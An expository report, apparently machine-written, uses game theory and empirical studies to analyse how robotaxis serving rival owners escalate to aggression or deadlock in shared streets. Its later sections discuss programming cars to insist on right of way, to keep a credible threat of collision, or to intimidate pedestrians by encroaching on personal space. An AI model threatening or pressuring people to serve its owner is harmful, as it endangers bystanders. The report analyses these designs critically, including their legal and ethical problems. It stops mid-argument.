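# Escalation between AI agents that serve different owners in shared spaces: evidence from self-driving cars

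## What happens when two agents with different owners want the same space?

A robotaxi is an autonomous vehicle (AV), meaning one driven by software, that carries paying passengers. In some cities, several companies now run robotaxis on the same streets. Each company writes its own driving software, and each car works for its own passenger. The cars usually keep out of one another's way, but occasionally two meet on a street where parked cars on both sides leave room for only one to pass, and one has to give way. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) describes a three-way case in Austin, Texas, where pedestrians filmed a Waymo, a Zoox and a Tesla Cybercab facing off in October 2026.

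The narrow street is a simple example of a wider problem with AI agents. Software acting for one person or company increasingly meets software acting for another, and the two may compete for something only one can have. Self-driving cars are useful for studying these encounters because they compete for physical space, the losses are easy to measure, and rival fleets already meet on public roads.

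These meetings can lead to escalation or deadlock. In escalation, agents become more aggressive over many meetings in response to each other's behaviour. For example, one company makes its cars pushier, a rival's cars begin to lose time, and the rival makes its own cars pushier too. In deadlock, no agent gets through because nothing settles who goes first. This can happen in a single meeting between two very mild cars.

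### Whom the agent serves

Economists call the party that delegates a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. An owner-loyal agent pursues its own principal's interests and gives weight to others' interests only where its design or a rule requires it. A robotaxi's principal is usually the company that operates it, but the passenger also has a claim to that role, and their interests can differ. For example, a passenger who is late for a train may accept harder braking than the company's lawyers would.

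*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) applies this vocabulary to AI and distinguishes two standards for judging a system. A system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of harm to others. It is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society, including the welfare of everyone it affects. The difference between the two standards consists of what economists call externalities, which are harms or benefits to outsiders. In one of the paper's examples, a developer builds a recommendation model to keep people engaged on a social network, learns that it sharply increases political polarisation, and leaves it running. The model is directly aligned because it does what its operator wants, but it is not socially aligned.

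A robotaxi that never gives way could be a success of the same kind, with no bug to fix. Its passenger arrives sooner and its owner completes more trips in a day, but it saves that time by delaying other people. Korinek and Balwit argued that social alignment generally needs outside intervention, through social norms, laws, markets or the architecture of the technology. Whether the narrow street needs such an intervention depends on what happens when both cars serve their owners, which we can work out with a small numerical example.

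### The contest in seconds

Suppose two cars reach the narrow stretch together. Each can insist (keep going) or yield (give way), and must choose before it can tell what the other will do. The table shows how many seconds one car loses in each case. The other car's losses are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Other car yields | Other car insists |
|---|---|---|
| This car insists | 0 | P |
| This car yields | 4 | 5 |

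If one car goes first and the other waits, the first loses nothing and the second loses 5 seconds. If both yield, they stop and hesitate, and each loses 4 seconds. If both insist on going first, each loses P seconds, and the size of P determines what kind of contest it is. These figures are invented, but the conclusions depend mainly on which losses are larger.

Let P be the loss from a crash, where P is far greater than 5. Game theorists call this a game of chicken, after the dare in which two drivers head straight at each other and the one who swerves loses face. Each side wants the other to yield, but the worst result for both is that neither does. Theorists predict what self-interested players will do by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. Chicken has two equilibria in which each car picks a move without randomizing. If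 car A insists and car B yields, A would lose 4 seconds by switching and B would lose P instead of 5, so neither switches. The same holds with the roles reversed. The cars can't tell from these losses which of the two equilibria they are in.

There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each car insists with some probability q. It is the only equilibrium that treats the cars alike, which makes it the natural prediction for two strangers with no rule to separate them. Against a car that insists with probability q, the expected losses are:

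- from insisting, q × P
- from yielding, 5q + 4(1 − q), which simplifies to 4 + q

A car is willing to randomise only if the two are equal. Setting qP = 4 + q gives q = 4/(P − 1).

If P = 401, a value chosen to keep the numbers round, then q is 1 per cent. Both cars insist in one meeting out of 10,000, and each loses 4.01 seconds on average. Almost all of that loss comes from hesitation, since both cars yield in 98 per cent of meetings. If they took turns instead, each would lose nothing half the time and 5 seconds the other half, an average of 2.5 seconds. Raising P does not close this gap. With P at 40,001, each car insists one-hundredth as often but still loses just over 4 seconds on average, because a larger crash penalty makes both cars more likely to yield without settling which should go first.

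Selfishness explains only part of the waste. Suppose both cars were socially aligned and counted the other's lost seconds as their own. If one car yields, the pair loses 5 seconds in total when the other goes and 8 when it yields too, so the other should go. If one car insists, the other should yield. Socially aligned cars therefore face the same two equilibria as selfish cars, and the same uncertainty about which one they are in. They need a convention, a shared rule for who yields that each has reason to follow as long as the others do. Traffic lights are a familiar example.

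### When braking replaces the crash

Suppose both cars have emergency braking that always works. If neither yields, they stop hard a metre apart and lose a little time working out who goes first. Let P be 4.5.

If the other car yields, a car still loses no time by insisting and 4 seconds by yielding. If the other car insists, a car now loses 4.5 seconds by insisting and 5 by yielding. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which insisting is each car's better move whatever the other does. Two cars loyal to their owners therefore both insist and lose 4.5 seconds each, although each would have lost only 4 if both had yielded.

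The example differs in one respect from the textbook form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) adds the condition that players should not be able to do better than mutual cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. On the narrow street they can, because each car loses 2.5 seconds on average when they take turns and 4 seconds when both yield. Cooperation here means going through in an orderly sequence, which doesn't happen when both cars yield.

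General aggression can last when P is 4.5 but not when P is 401. In a city where every car insists and P is 401, an owner who makes its own car yield cuts that car's loss from 401 seconds to 5, so universal insistence ends as soon as any owner reconsiders. If P is 4.5, the same change raises the loss from 4.5 seconds to 5. The city is then in an aggressive equilibrium, a stable state in which most agents are set to insist and no owner gains by making only its own agent milder.

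Better collision avoidance could therefore make aggression more stable, because it lowers the penalty for a clash, and the high penalty kept the cars cautious. The intermediate values show that this effect begins before P falls below 5.

| Cost to each car if both insist (seconds) | Chance that a car insists | Meetings in which both insist | Average loss per car (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 401 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 4.01 |
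| 41 | 10% | 1 in 100 | 4.10 |
| 9 | 50% | 1 in 4 | 4.50 |
| 6 | 80% | 64 in 100 | 4.80 |
| 4.5 | 100% | all | 4.50 |

As clashes become less harmful, cars insist more often, and over most of the range the average loss rises. A city would still be right to accept that trade, because a second lost to a hard stop is much less serious than an injury counted as a one-second loss. But safety equipment that protects people from the consequences of pushy driving also removes a reason for owners to avoid driving that way.

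Several things could break this chain. First, the advantage of insisting is small. At P = 4.5, when everybody else insists, a car that insists is only half a second better off than one that yields. If passengers dislike hard stops enough to count each as one extra second, P rises to 5.5 and the game is chicken again, although each car still insists 89 per cent of the time. A modest fine for causing a hard stop would work in the same direction.

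Fleet size also affects whether yielding is worthwhile. The argument treats every car as having a separate owner, but a robotaxi company decides for thousands of cars at once, and some of the cars they meet are its own. Suppose a company owns a share f of all cars, meetings are random, and everyone else's cars insist. If the company switches its whole fleet to yielding, its cars lose 4 seconds against one another and 5 against rivals, an average of 5 − f. This is less than the 4.5 seconds they lose by insisting if f exceeds one half. A company with most of the cars in a city would therefore gain by yielding on its own, while three companies of equal size would each keep insisting. A company could also have its cars take turns with each other and insist only against rivals, but this would solve the problem only within its own fleet.

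### Drift in a population of agents

So far the cars have chosen once, knowing how bad each outcome would be. Real owners adjust more gradually. They change a setting, check trip times, keep what works and copy competitors who do better. Evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed to explain animal behaviour, describes that kind of process.

Its standard model of conflict is the hawk-dove game, in which two animals compete for a resource worth V. A hawk fights until it is injured or its opponent backs down, and a dove retreats as soon as its opponent attacks. A hawk that meets a dove takes the whole resource, two doves share it, and two hawks fight, with each equally likely to win V or to lose C through injury. When C is greater than V, the population is stable when a fraction V/C of it are hawks. Otherwise, hawks do better against every opponent and take over the population. The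 first case is chicken and the second is the prisoner's dilemma, with C in place of P.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes the rule that moves a population from one mix to another, known as the replicator dynamics. A strategy that does better than the population's average becomes more common, in proportion to its advantage, and one that does worse becomes rarer. Nothing in the rule requires genes, and the same equations can stand for the spread of habits or norms. In this setting "drift" means a gradual change in the mix of behaviours that comes about because one behaviour keeps paying better, without anyone having aimed at the result. (Biologists also use the word for random change, which is a different matter.)

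When P is 401 and 2 per cent of cars insist, an insister loses 8.02 seconds on average and a yielder loses 4.02, so insisting becomes rarer. When only half a per cent insist, insisters lose less than yielders, so insisting spreads. The population settles at 1 per cent insisters. When P is 4.5, insisters always lose less time than yielders, so eventually every car insists. If a tenth of the cars insist, an insister loses 0.45 seconds on average and a yielder loses 4.1. If nine tenths insist, the losses are 4.05 and 4.9 seconds.

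The average delay is 4 seconds when every car yields. It falls as insistent cars appear, because an insistent car and a yielding one avoid the hesitation that occurs when two yielding cars meet. The average reaches its lowest point, about 3.4 seconds, when 43 per cent of cars insist. After that, clashes become common and the average climbs to 4.5 seconds. Anyone judging the change by average delay would therefore see traffic improve for much of the drift, and would find it worse than at the start only after about 86 per cent of cars had become insistent.

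The biological work that began this line of research gives some support to the idea that the relative cost of a clash governs the outcome. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) investigated why animals with dangerous weapons so seldom use them on their own kind; male snakes of many species, for example, wrestle without biting. They simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five strategies, scoring a win at 60 points, a serious injury at −100 and an unhurt retreat at 0, with smaller amounts for scratches and for time saved. In a population of hawks, a hawk averaged −19.5 points, while a "mouse" that fled at the first dangerous move averaged 19.5, so the hawk strategy was not stable. They also considered other scores. If an unhurt retreat was as costly as an injury, the hawk became the best strategy, whereas a heavier penalty for injury favoured caution even more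 strongly. The outcome therefore depends on the cost of a clash compared with the cost of backing off, just as P has to be compared with 5.

However, more dangerous weapons could also favour hawks. Maynard Smith and Price expected that striking first would win if a single dangerous move injured the opponent 90 per cent of the time instead of 10, because the victim would seldom be able to strike back. This probably does not apply to cars, because a head-on collision damages both at once and gives no advantage to the one that started it.

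Their most successful strategy was a "retaliator", which fought mildly unless its opponent turned dangerous, then replied in kind, and this kept hawks rare. Cars in the street example can't retaliate because each moves only once, so the example may overstate how easily aggression spreads among agents that can respond to one another. But escalation also requires agents that answer aggression with aggression. Whether retaliation deters the other side or provokes it depends on whether the other side learns to back off.

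### After both cars have stopped

Even with reliable brakes, two cars that have stopped nose to nose can't continue down the street until they settle which one backs up. P should include the time this takes.

Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, analysed contests of this sort, in which nobody can be hurt and whoever waits longer wins the prize. Both sides lose more the longer the contest lasts. He showed that no fixed waiting time is stable. If everybody waits two seconds, a contestant that waits three always wins, and once the loss from the usual wait exceeds half the value of the prize, a contestant that leaves at once does better than the rest. In the stable pattern, waiting times are random, with many short waits and a few very long ones, and the loss a contestant is prepared to accept from waiting equals, on average, the value of the prize.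 Contestants gain nothing on average, because their losses from waiting offset the value of the prizes they win.

On the street, going first saves 5 seconds. Under this solution, a standoff lasts 2.5 seconds on average and each car has an even chance of losing another 5 by giving way, so the average loss is 5 seconds. Adding the loss from the hard stop itself puts P slightly above 5, which makes the game chicken again. The assumption that P is 4.5 therefore holds only if something ends the standoff faster than a contest of patience would. If the cars' software has no good way to end it, P could be very large. A five-minute standoff, or P = 300, would reduce the chance of insisting to 1.3 per cent, close to the level produced by fear of a crash, provided that owners notice the delays and respond to them.

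This kind of deadlock can also happen between cars with the same owner. IBTimes UK's *Waymo Robotaxis Trigger Traffic Jam on San Francisco Street* described three cars from the same company stuck on a residential street, two of them so close that their fenders seemed to touch. The jam began to clear after a worker in a safety vest opened the door of one car, which then backed up. Since these cars were not competing, a photograph of two rival robotaxis bumper to bumper is, by itself, poor evidence that competition between their owners caused the deadlock.

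Maynard Smith also found that such contests can end at once if both sides can recognise a difference between them, such as which arrived first. A rule that the first to arrive stays and the second leaves is stable, even if arriving first gives no advantage in a contest, because anyone who breaks the rule meets an opponent prepared to outlast them. The reverse rule is equally stable. If each car arrives first about half the time, the average loss falls to 2.5 seconds.

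The difference need not be fair, and could be just the brand of the car. If one company's cars always insist and another's always yield, and a clash wastes more than 5 seconds, neither company gains by being the only one to change. Game theorists find that two separate populations end up in this pattern when each adapts only to the other. A balanced mix of insisting and yielding is unstable, because a small difference in boldness grows until one side does all the yielding.

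There is experimental evidence that self-interested cars can settle on an order without anyone imposing it. In *How Bad is Selfish Driving?*, Zanardi, Sessa and colleagues (2022) trained two to four simulated cars to cross an intersection or merge, with each car learning to reduce only its own penalty. Separate training runs produced different "driving cultures", in which the cars let each other through in different orders. The worst outcome observed in each scenario had a total penalty between 1.16 and 1.41 times that of the best one found. None was as bad as the prisoner's dilemma on the narrow street, where the same ratio is 1.8 if both cars insist at P = 4.5, because together they lose 9 seconds instead of 5. Zanardi and colleagues acknowledged that the true worst case could be higher, as they had only five to ten trained outcomes for each scenario. More important for rival fleets, the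 simulated cars were tested with the same partners they had learned alongside. Cars from different companies learn separately, so two that meet may each have learned to go first.

### Three outcomes to tell apart

The models allow three possible outcomes for agents loyal to different owners, and evidence from real fleets or experiments is needed to tell which one occurs. Under stable aggression, cars on all sides push ahead, hard stops are frequent, and a company that makes its own cars less aggressive lengthens their trips. Under deadlock, cars stand still until a person or outside event frees them, which can happen even when their settings are mild. If one company's cars always give way, traffic may look smooth and free of conflict while that company's passengers bear the whole delay.

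Greater assertiveness alone does not show that a fleet is escalating, because the fleet may instead be leaving a state in which everybody hesitated, which would help its rivals too. Average delay cannot distinguish two fleets taking turns from one fleet always yielding, since it is 2.5 seconds per car in both cases.

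## Why does a car that always yields get stuck?

A company could try to avoid all clashes by building cars that give way to everyone. On the narrow street, the other side would then always insist on going first, and the car would lose 5 seconds each time. One such delay hardly matters, but if somebody new enters the gap every 5 seconds, the car never gets through.

A robot that stops for every person in its path may make little or no progress in a crowd, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, traced it to the way most autonomous vehicles treat pedestrians as obstacles. A basic safety system typically stops the vehicle when its laser scanner detects anything within a short distance. This protects people, but anyone who discovers it can use it to take priority over the vehicle.

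### Crossing without risk

*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) notes that pedestrians on city streets usually let cars go first, even where the pedestrians have the right of way. They have far more to lose from a collision, and they can't be sure that the driver is sober and paying attention. Careful drivers benefit from careless ones, because pedestrians who can't tell them apart yield to both. The paper argues that an AV removes this doubt. If the car has enough room to brake, a pedestrian who steps out knows that it will stop, and can "cross with impunity". Cyclists can ride in the middle of the lane for the same reason.

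Michieli and Badia (2018) modelled a similar encounter in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*. They gave the AV a loss of 400 for hitting a pedestrian and 200 for hitting a cyclist, which made stopping its better move whatever the other party did. In the only equilibrium, the cyclist rides on and the AV stops. Against a human driver, the cyclist could reasonably ride on or yield, and yields about 94 per cent of the time in the mixed equilibrium. The result assumes that the cyclist can tell whether the approaching vehicle is an AV or has a human driver.

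Millard-Ball did not think the outcome was entirely bad. Planners could respond with fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking, or accept slower cars and give more of the street to pedestrians. But he also expected AVs to exploit one another by cutting in, "safe in the knowledge that the other car will yield and brake". Exploitation by rival fleets matters more than exploitation by pedestrians, because a pedestrian has to guess how a car will behave, while a company can measure how a competitor's cars respond and program thousands of its own to take advantage.

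### Chicken in many small steps

In the narrow-street example each side moves once, but real road users adjust their speed all the way to the meeting point. Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, therefore replaced the single decision with a series of them, in a model called sequential chicken. Two agents, Y and X, approach an unmarked junction at right angles. Either can be a vehicle or a pedestrian. The rules are as follows:

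- Each path is a row of squares, and y and x count how many squares each agent has left before the paths cross.
- Time passes in turns. On every turn, both agents choose at the same moment to advance one square (slow) or two (fast).
- Neither can steer, stop completely or send a message, so each learns about the other only from its position.
- An agent that gets through after T turns loses T × U_time, where U_time is the value of one turn. If the two collide, each instead suffers a penalty, U_crash.

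Every turn is a small game of chicken. Its outcomes are new positions, from which the agents play again:

| | X goes slow | X goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Y goes slow | v(y−1, x−1) | v(y−1, x−2) |
| Y goes fast | v(y−2, x−1) | v(y−2, x−2) |

Here v is the pair of results that the two agents can expect from a position if both play well from then on. The value of the current position, v(y, x), is the pair they can expect at a Nash equilibrium of this two-by-two game. The definition refers to itself, but every move brings both agents closer to the junction, so the series must end in a crossing or a crash. We know the value of each, so we can calculate backwards from the end.

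Like the narrow-street game, these small games can have several equilibria. Fox and colleagues devised a procedure for choosing among them, "meta-strategy convergence", which is meant to lead both agents to the same equilibrium independently. When the agents are alike, both randomise with the same probabilities.

### Solving a small case by hand

Suppose two people are walking towards the same spot in an office building. A turn lasts two seconds, so a square takes one second at full speed, and each slow move costs a walker one second. A bump costs each of them 3 seconds, on top of any time already lost. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, counted a collision whenever both agents were on square 0 or 1 at the same time, and we can do the same. (With only one collision square, a fast walker could jump over it.)

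If both walkers are two squares away, a bump is unavoidable, because every choice of speeds puts them both on squares 0 and 1. Their last chance to avoid a bump is therefore at three squares away. The table shows one walker's loss in seconds.

| At three squares | Other goes fast | Other goes slow |
|---|---|---|
| Go fast | 3 | 0 |
| Go slow | 1 | 4 |

If both walkers go fast, they bump and each loses 3 seconds. If both go slow, each loses 1 second and they bump on the next turn, for a total loss of 4 seconds each. If only one slows, that walker loses 1 second and the other gets through with no delay. Let p be the chance that each goes slow. A walker who goes fast loses 3(1 − p) seconds on average, and one who goes slow loses (1 − p) + 4p, or 1 + 3p. The two are equal when p is one third, and each walker then loses 2 seconds on average.

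We can now step back to four squares.

| At four squares | Other goes fast | Other goes slow |
|---|---|---|
| Go fast | 3 | 0 |
| Go slow | 2 | 3 |

If both go fast, they reach the two-square position and bump. If both slow down, each loses a second and they reach the three-square game, where each loses another 2. If only one slows, that walker has to slow again on the next turn to stay clear, and loses 2 seconds in all. If p is the chance that the other walker slows, a walker loses an average of 3(1 − p) seconds by going fast now and 2 + p by going slow. These are equal when p is one quarter. From five squares, the same method gives a p of about 24 per cent.

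The chance of yielding rises from 24 to 25 to 33 per cent as the walkers approach. If the penalty for a collision is 100 seconds instead of 3, the chance at three squares is 49.5 per cent. It stays below one half there because both slowing down is as dangerous as both pressing on. Soni and Fox described the same pattern over longer approaches. The chance of yielding on each turn climbs towards one half, and the chance that neither agent has yet yielded shrinks but never reaches zero. On a grid this coarse, the climb can be uneven when the collision penalty is very large. Once one agent has slowed and the other has not, the order in which they pass is settled.

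### Why some threat has to remain

If a robot that always slows down replaces one of the walkers, the other person, at four squares, loses nothing by going fast and at least a second by going slow. So the person goes fast, the robot loses 2 seconds, and the next person does the same. Fox and colleagues concluded that if agents signal their intentions only through their positions, the best strategies for both must leave some chance of a collision. Game theorists would call this a credible threat, meaning that others believe it and change what they do because of it. A driver can't expect others to keep believing the threat if the driver never carries it out.

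The chance that the car insists can be very small. On the narrow street, a pedestrian who would give up about a million seconds to avoid a crash would be undecided between yielding and insisting if the car insisted in four of every million meetings. Collisions would be even rarer, because the car and the pedestrian would both have to insist in the same meeting.

However, the threat is so rare that nobody could learn of it from their own experience. Pedestrians believe that human drivers might fail to stop because they know some drivers are drunk or distracted. An AV company would have to create that belief another way, perhaps by announcing the policy, and few companies would want to tell the public that their cars occasionally choose not to stop. The conclusion also depends on position being the only signal, and Fox and colleagues suggested other forms of signalling and control to reduce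 the risk.

### When one side has more to lose

So far a crash has been equally bad for both sides, but a pedestrian hit by a car suffers far more than the people inside it. Camara and Fox reported that when a crash would harm one agent more, the optimal strategy for that weaker agent is to yield more often. In Soni and Fox's account, the weaker agent is as likely to yield as before, but the stronger agent yields less. In both accounts, the stronger agent wins more often.

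In the mixed equilibrium of the narrow-street game, the more vulnerable party goes first more often. Suppose a crash is as bad as a 401-second delay for the car and a 40,001-second delay for the pedestrian. Each side has to insist just often enough to keep the other undecided between insisting and yielding, so the pedestrian insists in 1 per cent of meetings and the car in only 0.01 per cent.

The outcome depends on how an equilibrium is selected. Meta-strategy convergence starts from an equal blend of the possible equilibria, and each agent then repeatedly chooses its best reply to the other's average behaviour so far. With these figures, both begin by yielding. As the average rate of insisting falls, insisting becomes the better choice for the car before it does for the pedestrian, because the car has less to lose. The pedestrian then has good reason to keep yielding. The stronger road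 user therefore goes first if road users settle on an order in roughly this way, but the structure of chicken alone does not guarantee it.

Camara and Fox concluded that buying a heavy vehicle such as an SUV can be rational for someone who values time highly, because it lowers the owner's perceived risk, which encourages other people to give way and saves the owner time. But if others respond by buying heavier vehicles too, the advantage disappears and the result is an arms race. Camara and Fox thought that this already seemed to be happening in some populations, and they suggested taxes or other penalties to discourage it. In this kind of escalation, people compete through the vehicles they buy, even though every driver may behave sensibly on the road.

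### What people do when they play

The theory doesn't specify how much people will risk to save time. Fox, Camara and their collaborators tried to measure this in a series of experiments, beginning with a board game. In *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* (Camara, Romano and colleagues, 2018), 16 people played in pairs on a cross-shaped board, each starting ten squares from the junction. On every turn, both players secretly chose a card marked 1 or 2, revealed it and moved that many squares. They played three games as if commuting to work, and three more in which the first across won two chocolates, the second won one, and both got nothing if they collided.

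The players put almost no weight on avoiding a crash compared with saving time. When they played for chocolate, they collided more often, and the average gap between first and second fell from 1.37 squares to 1.13. The prizes may have encouraged this, since a player who would otherwise have come second lost only one chocolate by crashing.

In *Towards pedestrian-AV interaction*, Camara, Cosar and colleagues (2018) then had people play the game on foot. Nine pairs of staff and students walked along a grid of 40-centimetre squares while a laser scanner, or lidar, tracked them. An experimenter called a turn about every two seconds, and each pair played five games. To fit the model, the researchers assumed that a walker followed the optimal strategy most of the time and otherwise picked a speed at random. In the best fit, walkers picked at random 11 per cent of the time, which the researchers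 interpreted as the proportion of actions that departed from optimal play.

In the same fit, avoiding a collision was worth two thirds of a turn, or roughly 1.3 seconds. Camara and Fox's later review gave the figure as around 3 seconds. Most people would give up far more than either to avoid being hit by a car.

In a third version, Camara, Cosar and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous Game Theory Pedestrian Modelling Method for Autonomous Vehicles*, let nine pairs walk naturally from six metres away and divided their movements into squares and turns afterwards. Tracking errors left 14 usable games from six pairs. The share of departures was again 11 per cent, and a collision was about as bad as losing half a turn. But a turn now lasted only 0.09 seconds so, taken literally, bumping into someone was as bad as a delay of less than a twentieth of a second. The estimates evidently depend on how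 the experimenter divides time into turns, and are too unstable to build into a car.

People in virtual reality behaved very differently and usually let the car go first. Camara, Dickinson and Fox (2021), in *Evaluating Pedestrian Interaction Preferences with a Game Theoretic Autonomous Vehicle*, asked people wearing headsets to cross a road as they normally would. A virtual car approached at 30 km/h and could slow to 15 km/h, but never stopped. In the first experiment, 11 participants had 55 encounters with the car in total and crossed ahead of it in only six. Most slowed down almost as soon as they saw it. Those who crossed first usually did so after a few trials, once they were familiar with how it drove.

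Two smaller experiments followed, with nine and six participants. In the second of these, held in a park, people crossed first in 30 of 88 encounters with a small single-person vehicle that could slow to 4 km/h, compared with 12 of 130 encounters with the full-sized car. The researchers attributed the difference more to the vehicle's lower speed than to its appearance. In all three experiments, the best fit gave a value of 330 to avoiding a crash and zero to saving time. The data could not distinguish 330 from an infinitely large value, so it is not a reliable measurement and means only that avoiding the car outweighed everything else.

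Soni and Fox ran the first test with a real vehicle. They asked 27 people to cross 20 times each in front of a small self-driving car with a safety passenger on board. The car moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and the participants took tiny steps to slow themselves by a similar proportion. Pedestrians won 57 per cent of the contested encounters. As the model predicts, the chance that they had already yielded rose along an S-shaped curve, from near zero at four metres to almost certain close to the car. The model fitted the data best when a collision was treated as equal to losing 3 seconds, whereas the car's own software was set to 100.

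The model thus captures the general shape of people's behaviour, but the value of U_crash varies with the setting. The settings are hard to compare directly, because the laboratory participants mostly faced another walker while the virtual-reality participants faced a car. Still, Camara and colleagues suggested that people in the laboratory knew the experiment was safe and that some treated it as a race, which plausibly explains the laboratory results.

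Pedestrians who know that an AV will always brake also have good reason to think that a collision won't happen, so the unrealistic laboratory results may be a fair guide to how people would treat a perfectly cautious car. In the real-vehicle experiment, the safety passenger made three emergency stops, and each participant involved said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator and would not have been so aggressive without that protection. In virtual reality, by contrast, nobody had told the participants that the car was autonomous, so they had no particular reason to expect it to stop.

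### Do people exploit cautious vehicles?

The best-known field evidence comes from CityMobil2, a European project that ran automated minibuses in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. Madigan, Nordhoff and colleagues (2019) analysed 22 hours of video from the trials in *Understanding interactions between Automated Road Transport Systems and other road users*. The minibuses stopped for anyone who stepped in front of them. According to Camara, Dickinson and Fox, some pedestrians learned this within a few days and began stepping out on purpose, about once every three hours. At that rate, the 22 hours of video would contain about seven cases.

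Seven deliberate interruptions are a nuisance, but far too few to keep a vehicle stuck. *Game Theory For Self-Driving Cars* (Camara and Fox, 2020) notes that most of these pedestrians did it for fun, which also fits poorly with the sequential chicken model, where people step out to save time. Such incidents could become rarer if the novelty wears off, or more common if people in a hurry learn from the pranksters that stepping out works.

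Surveys suggest that many people would take more risks around AVs. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a study of how pedestrians respond to automated trucks, summarises several earlier studies. In one, a survey of 493 people in Australia by Zhao and colleagues, respondents were more willing to cross in risky situations in front of AVs than in front of human-driven vehicles, and they thought the AVs less dangerous. In another, Feng and colleagues surveyed 589 people in China and found that those who trusted AVs more were more willing to cross. These results are stated intentions, though, and people may take fewer risks at a real kerb than they say they would.

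Results from simulator studies are more mixed. In *Gentlemen on the Road* (2020), a virtual crossing experiment set on a small Korean road, several participants were more careful around AVs because they could not see a driver and did not know whether the car would yield. Others took bigger risks, such as crossing without looking, except in front of large vehicles. Camara, Dickinson and Fox also cited a virtual-reality study by Nuñez Velasco and colleagues that found no difference in crossing between vehicle types. People may therefore need to learn that a vehicle is cautious before they take advantage of it, because they cannot infer this from the lack of a driver.

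There is less evidence about human drivers. *Driving Next to Automated Vehicles* (Zhang, Ling and Awad, 2023) used an online survey to ask drivers how they would act in chicken and other game scenarios. Drivers who had an aggressive style or were under time pressure were more likely to choose aggressive actions. The effect of the other vehicle's style depended on the scenario, so drivers will not necessarily treat a mild car the same way in every situation.

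Outside traffic, LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* (2021) reported that people expect AI to be benevolent but are less willing to compromise with it, and sometimes exploit it. Together, the studies suggest that people will probably exploit predictable AVs sometimes. That the cars would get completely stuck is still a prediction, and it applies to crowded streets where everyone has learned how they behave.

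Drivers may not even like a car that always yields to them. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) found that human drivers felt less stress and hesitated less when a self-driving car adjusted its movements to theirs in familiar ways than when it followed a fixed pattern such as simply yielding. The adaptive car may be easier to deal with because its movements help both sides work out who is going first.

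### Is it acceptable to threaten people?

Engineers normally have a duty to make their products safe for the public. A car programmed to collide with people occasionally, so that others will get out of its way, appears to violate that duty. Camara and Fox accepted this objection and warned that the law might treat a death caused by such a program as premeditated, and therefore closer to murder than to an accident. The UK Law Commission also considered their model in its 2019 work on autonomous vehicles, which raised the question of whether a machine may deliberately cause members of the public any harm or inconvenience.

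Camara and Fox proposed replacing the collision with a milder penalty. The equations require pedestrians to expect some loss from insisting on going first, but the loss need not be an injury. They mentioned horns and jets of water, then concentrated on the discomfort people feel when others come too close. Psychologists have found that personal space extends to about 1.2 metres and social space to about 3.6. A vehicle that moves a little closer before stopping could make stepping out unpleasant without touching anyone.

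A milder threat has to be carried out more often. By the narrow-street figures, a car whose only threat is a 9-second unpleasantness has to refuse to yield in half of its meetings, and below 5 seconds the threat stops working. The public would face frequent unpleasantness instead of a very small risk of serious harm. That is probably better, but it would make intimidation a routine part of how the car drives.

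Whether the car can do this safely depends on its speed. Camara and Fox defined two distances between the car and a pedestrian. At less than the first, vt + v²/(2μg), the car can no longer stop in time. Here v is the car's speed, t its reaction time, μ the friction between tyres and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity. At more than the second, vs + wv/u, the pedestrian can always get clear without the car's help. Here s is the pedestrian's reaction time, w the car's width and u the pedestrian's walking speed. Between the two distances is a "trust zone", where only the car can prevent a collision.

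The trust zone runs from 4.3 to 9.6 metres for a car two metres wide moving at 5 metres per second (18 km/h), assuming reaction times of half a second, friction of 0.7 and a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second. A car that keeps rolling into this zone puts pressure on the pedestrian but can still brake. It can't safely enter the pedestrian's 1.2 metres of personal space at that speed. With the same reaction time and friction, it would first have to slow to about 7 km/h, a speed more practical for a delivery robot than for a robotaxi.

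Even this milder approach has problems. Camara and Fox acknowledged that its legal status is unclear, and compared it with Facebook's widely criticised experiment in making some users sad without their consent. Discomfort may also fade as people learn that the car always stops in the end, which would bring back the original problem. The people least able to get out of the way would also be under threat for longest, because the trust zone in this example extends to almost 17 metres for somebody who walks at half the normal speed.

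## Will owners choose aggressive agents?

A robotaxi company decides how its cars will behave long before they meet a rival's cars on the road. Its engineers choose how small a gap a car will enter and how much delay they will accept to avoid a hard stop, and those choices apply to the whole fleet in thousands of encounters. We can treat this decision as a game that the owners play before their agents meet. Economists call this strategic delegation.

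### Sending a tougher agent

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party to a conflict can gain by giving up its freedom to back down, provided the other side knows it has done so. It can do this by handing the decision to someone whose instructions or character rule out concessions. For example, a seller who would accept a low price may do better by sending an agent known for refusing low prices.

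The same trick works on the narrow street. Suppose each car loses 401 seconds in a clash. As before, two ordinary cars each insist in 1 per cent of meetings and lose 4.01 seconds on average. Owner A now programs its car to treat a clash as a loss of only 4.5 seconds, instead of the real 401. For this car, insisting is the better move whatever the other car does. If B's car can tell that A's car will insist, it yields every time, because it would lose 401 seconds by insisting and only 5 by yielding. A's average loss falls from 4.01 seconds to zero, and B's rises from 4.01 to 5.

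The two cars together now lose 5 seconds per meeting instead of 8.02. A's aggression settles who goes first, as a convention would, and B's passengers bear the delay.

A smaller increase in aggression can leave A worse off. Suppose A's car treats a clash as a loss of 41 seconds instead of 4.5. If the cars settle into the mixed equilibrium, B's car insists in 10 per cent of meetings, because that is the rate at which A's car expects the same loss from either move. A's real loss then rises to 4.46 seconds, while B's stays at 4.01. In this equilibrium, A gains only if its car is so aggressive that B's car has no reason to contest the street.

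B can also send an aggressive car. The table shows what A loses per meeting, in seconds.

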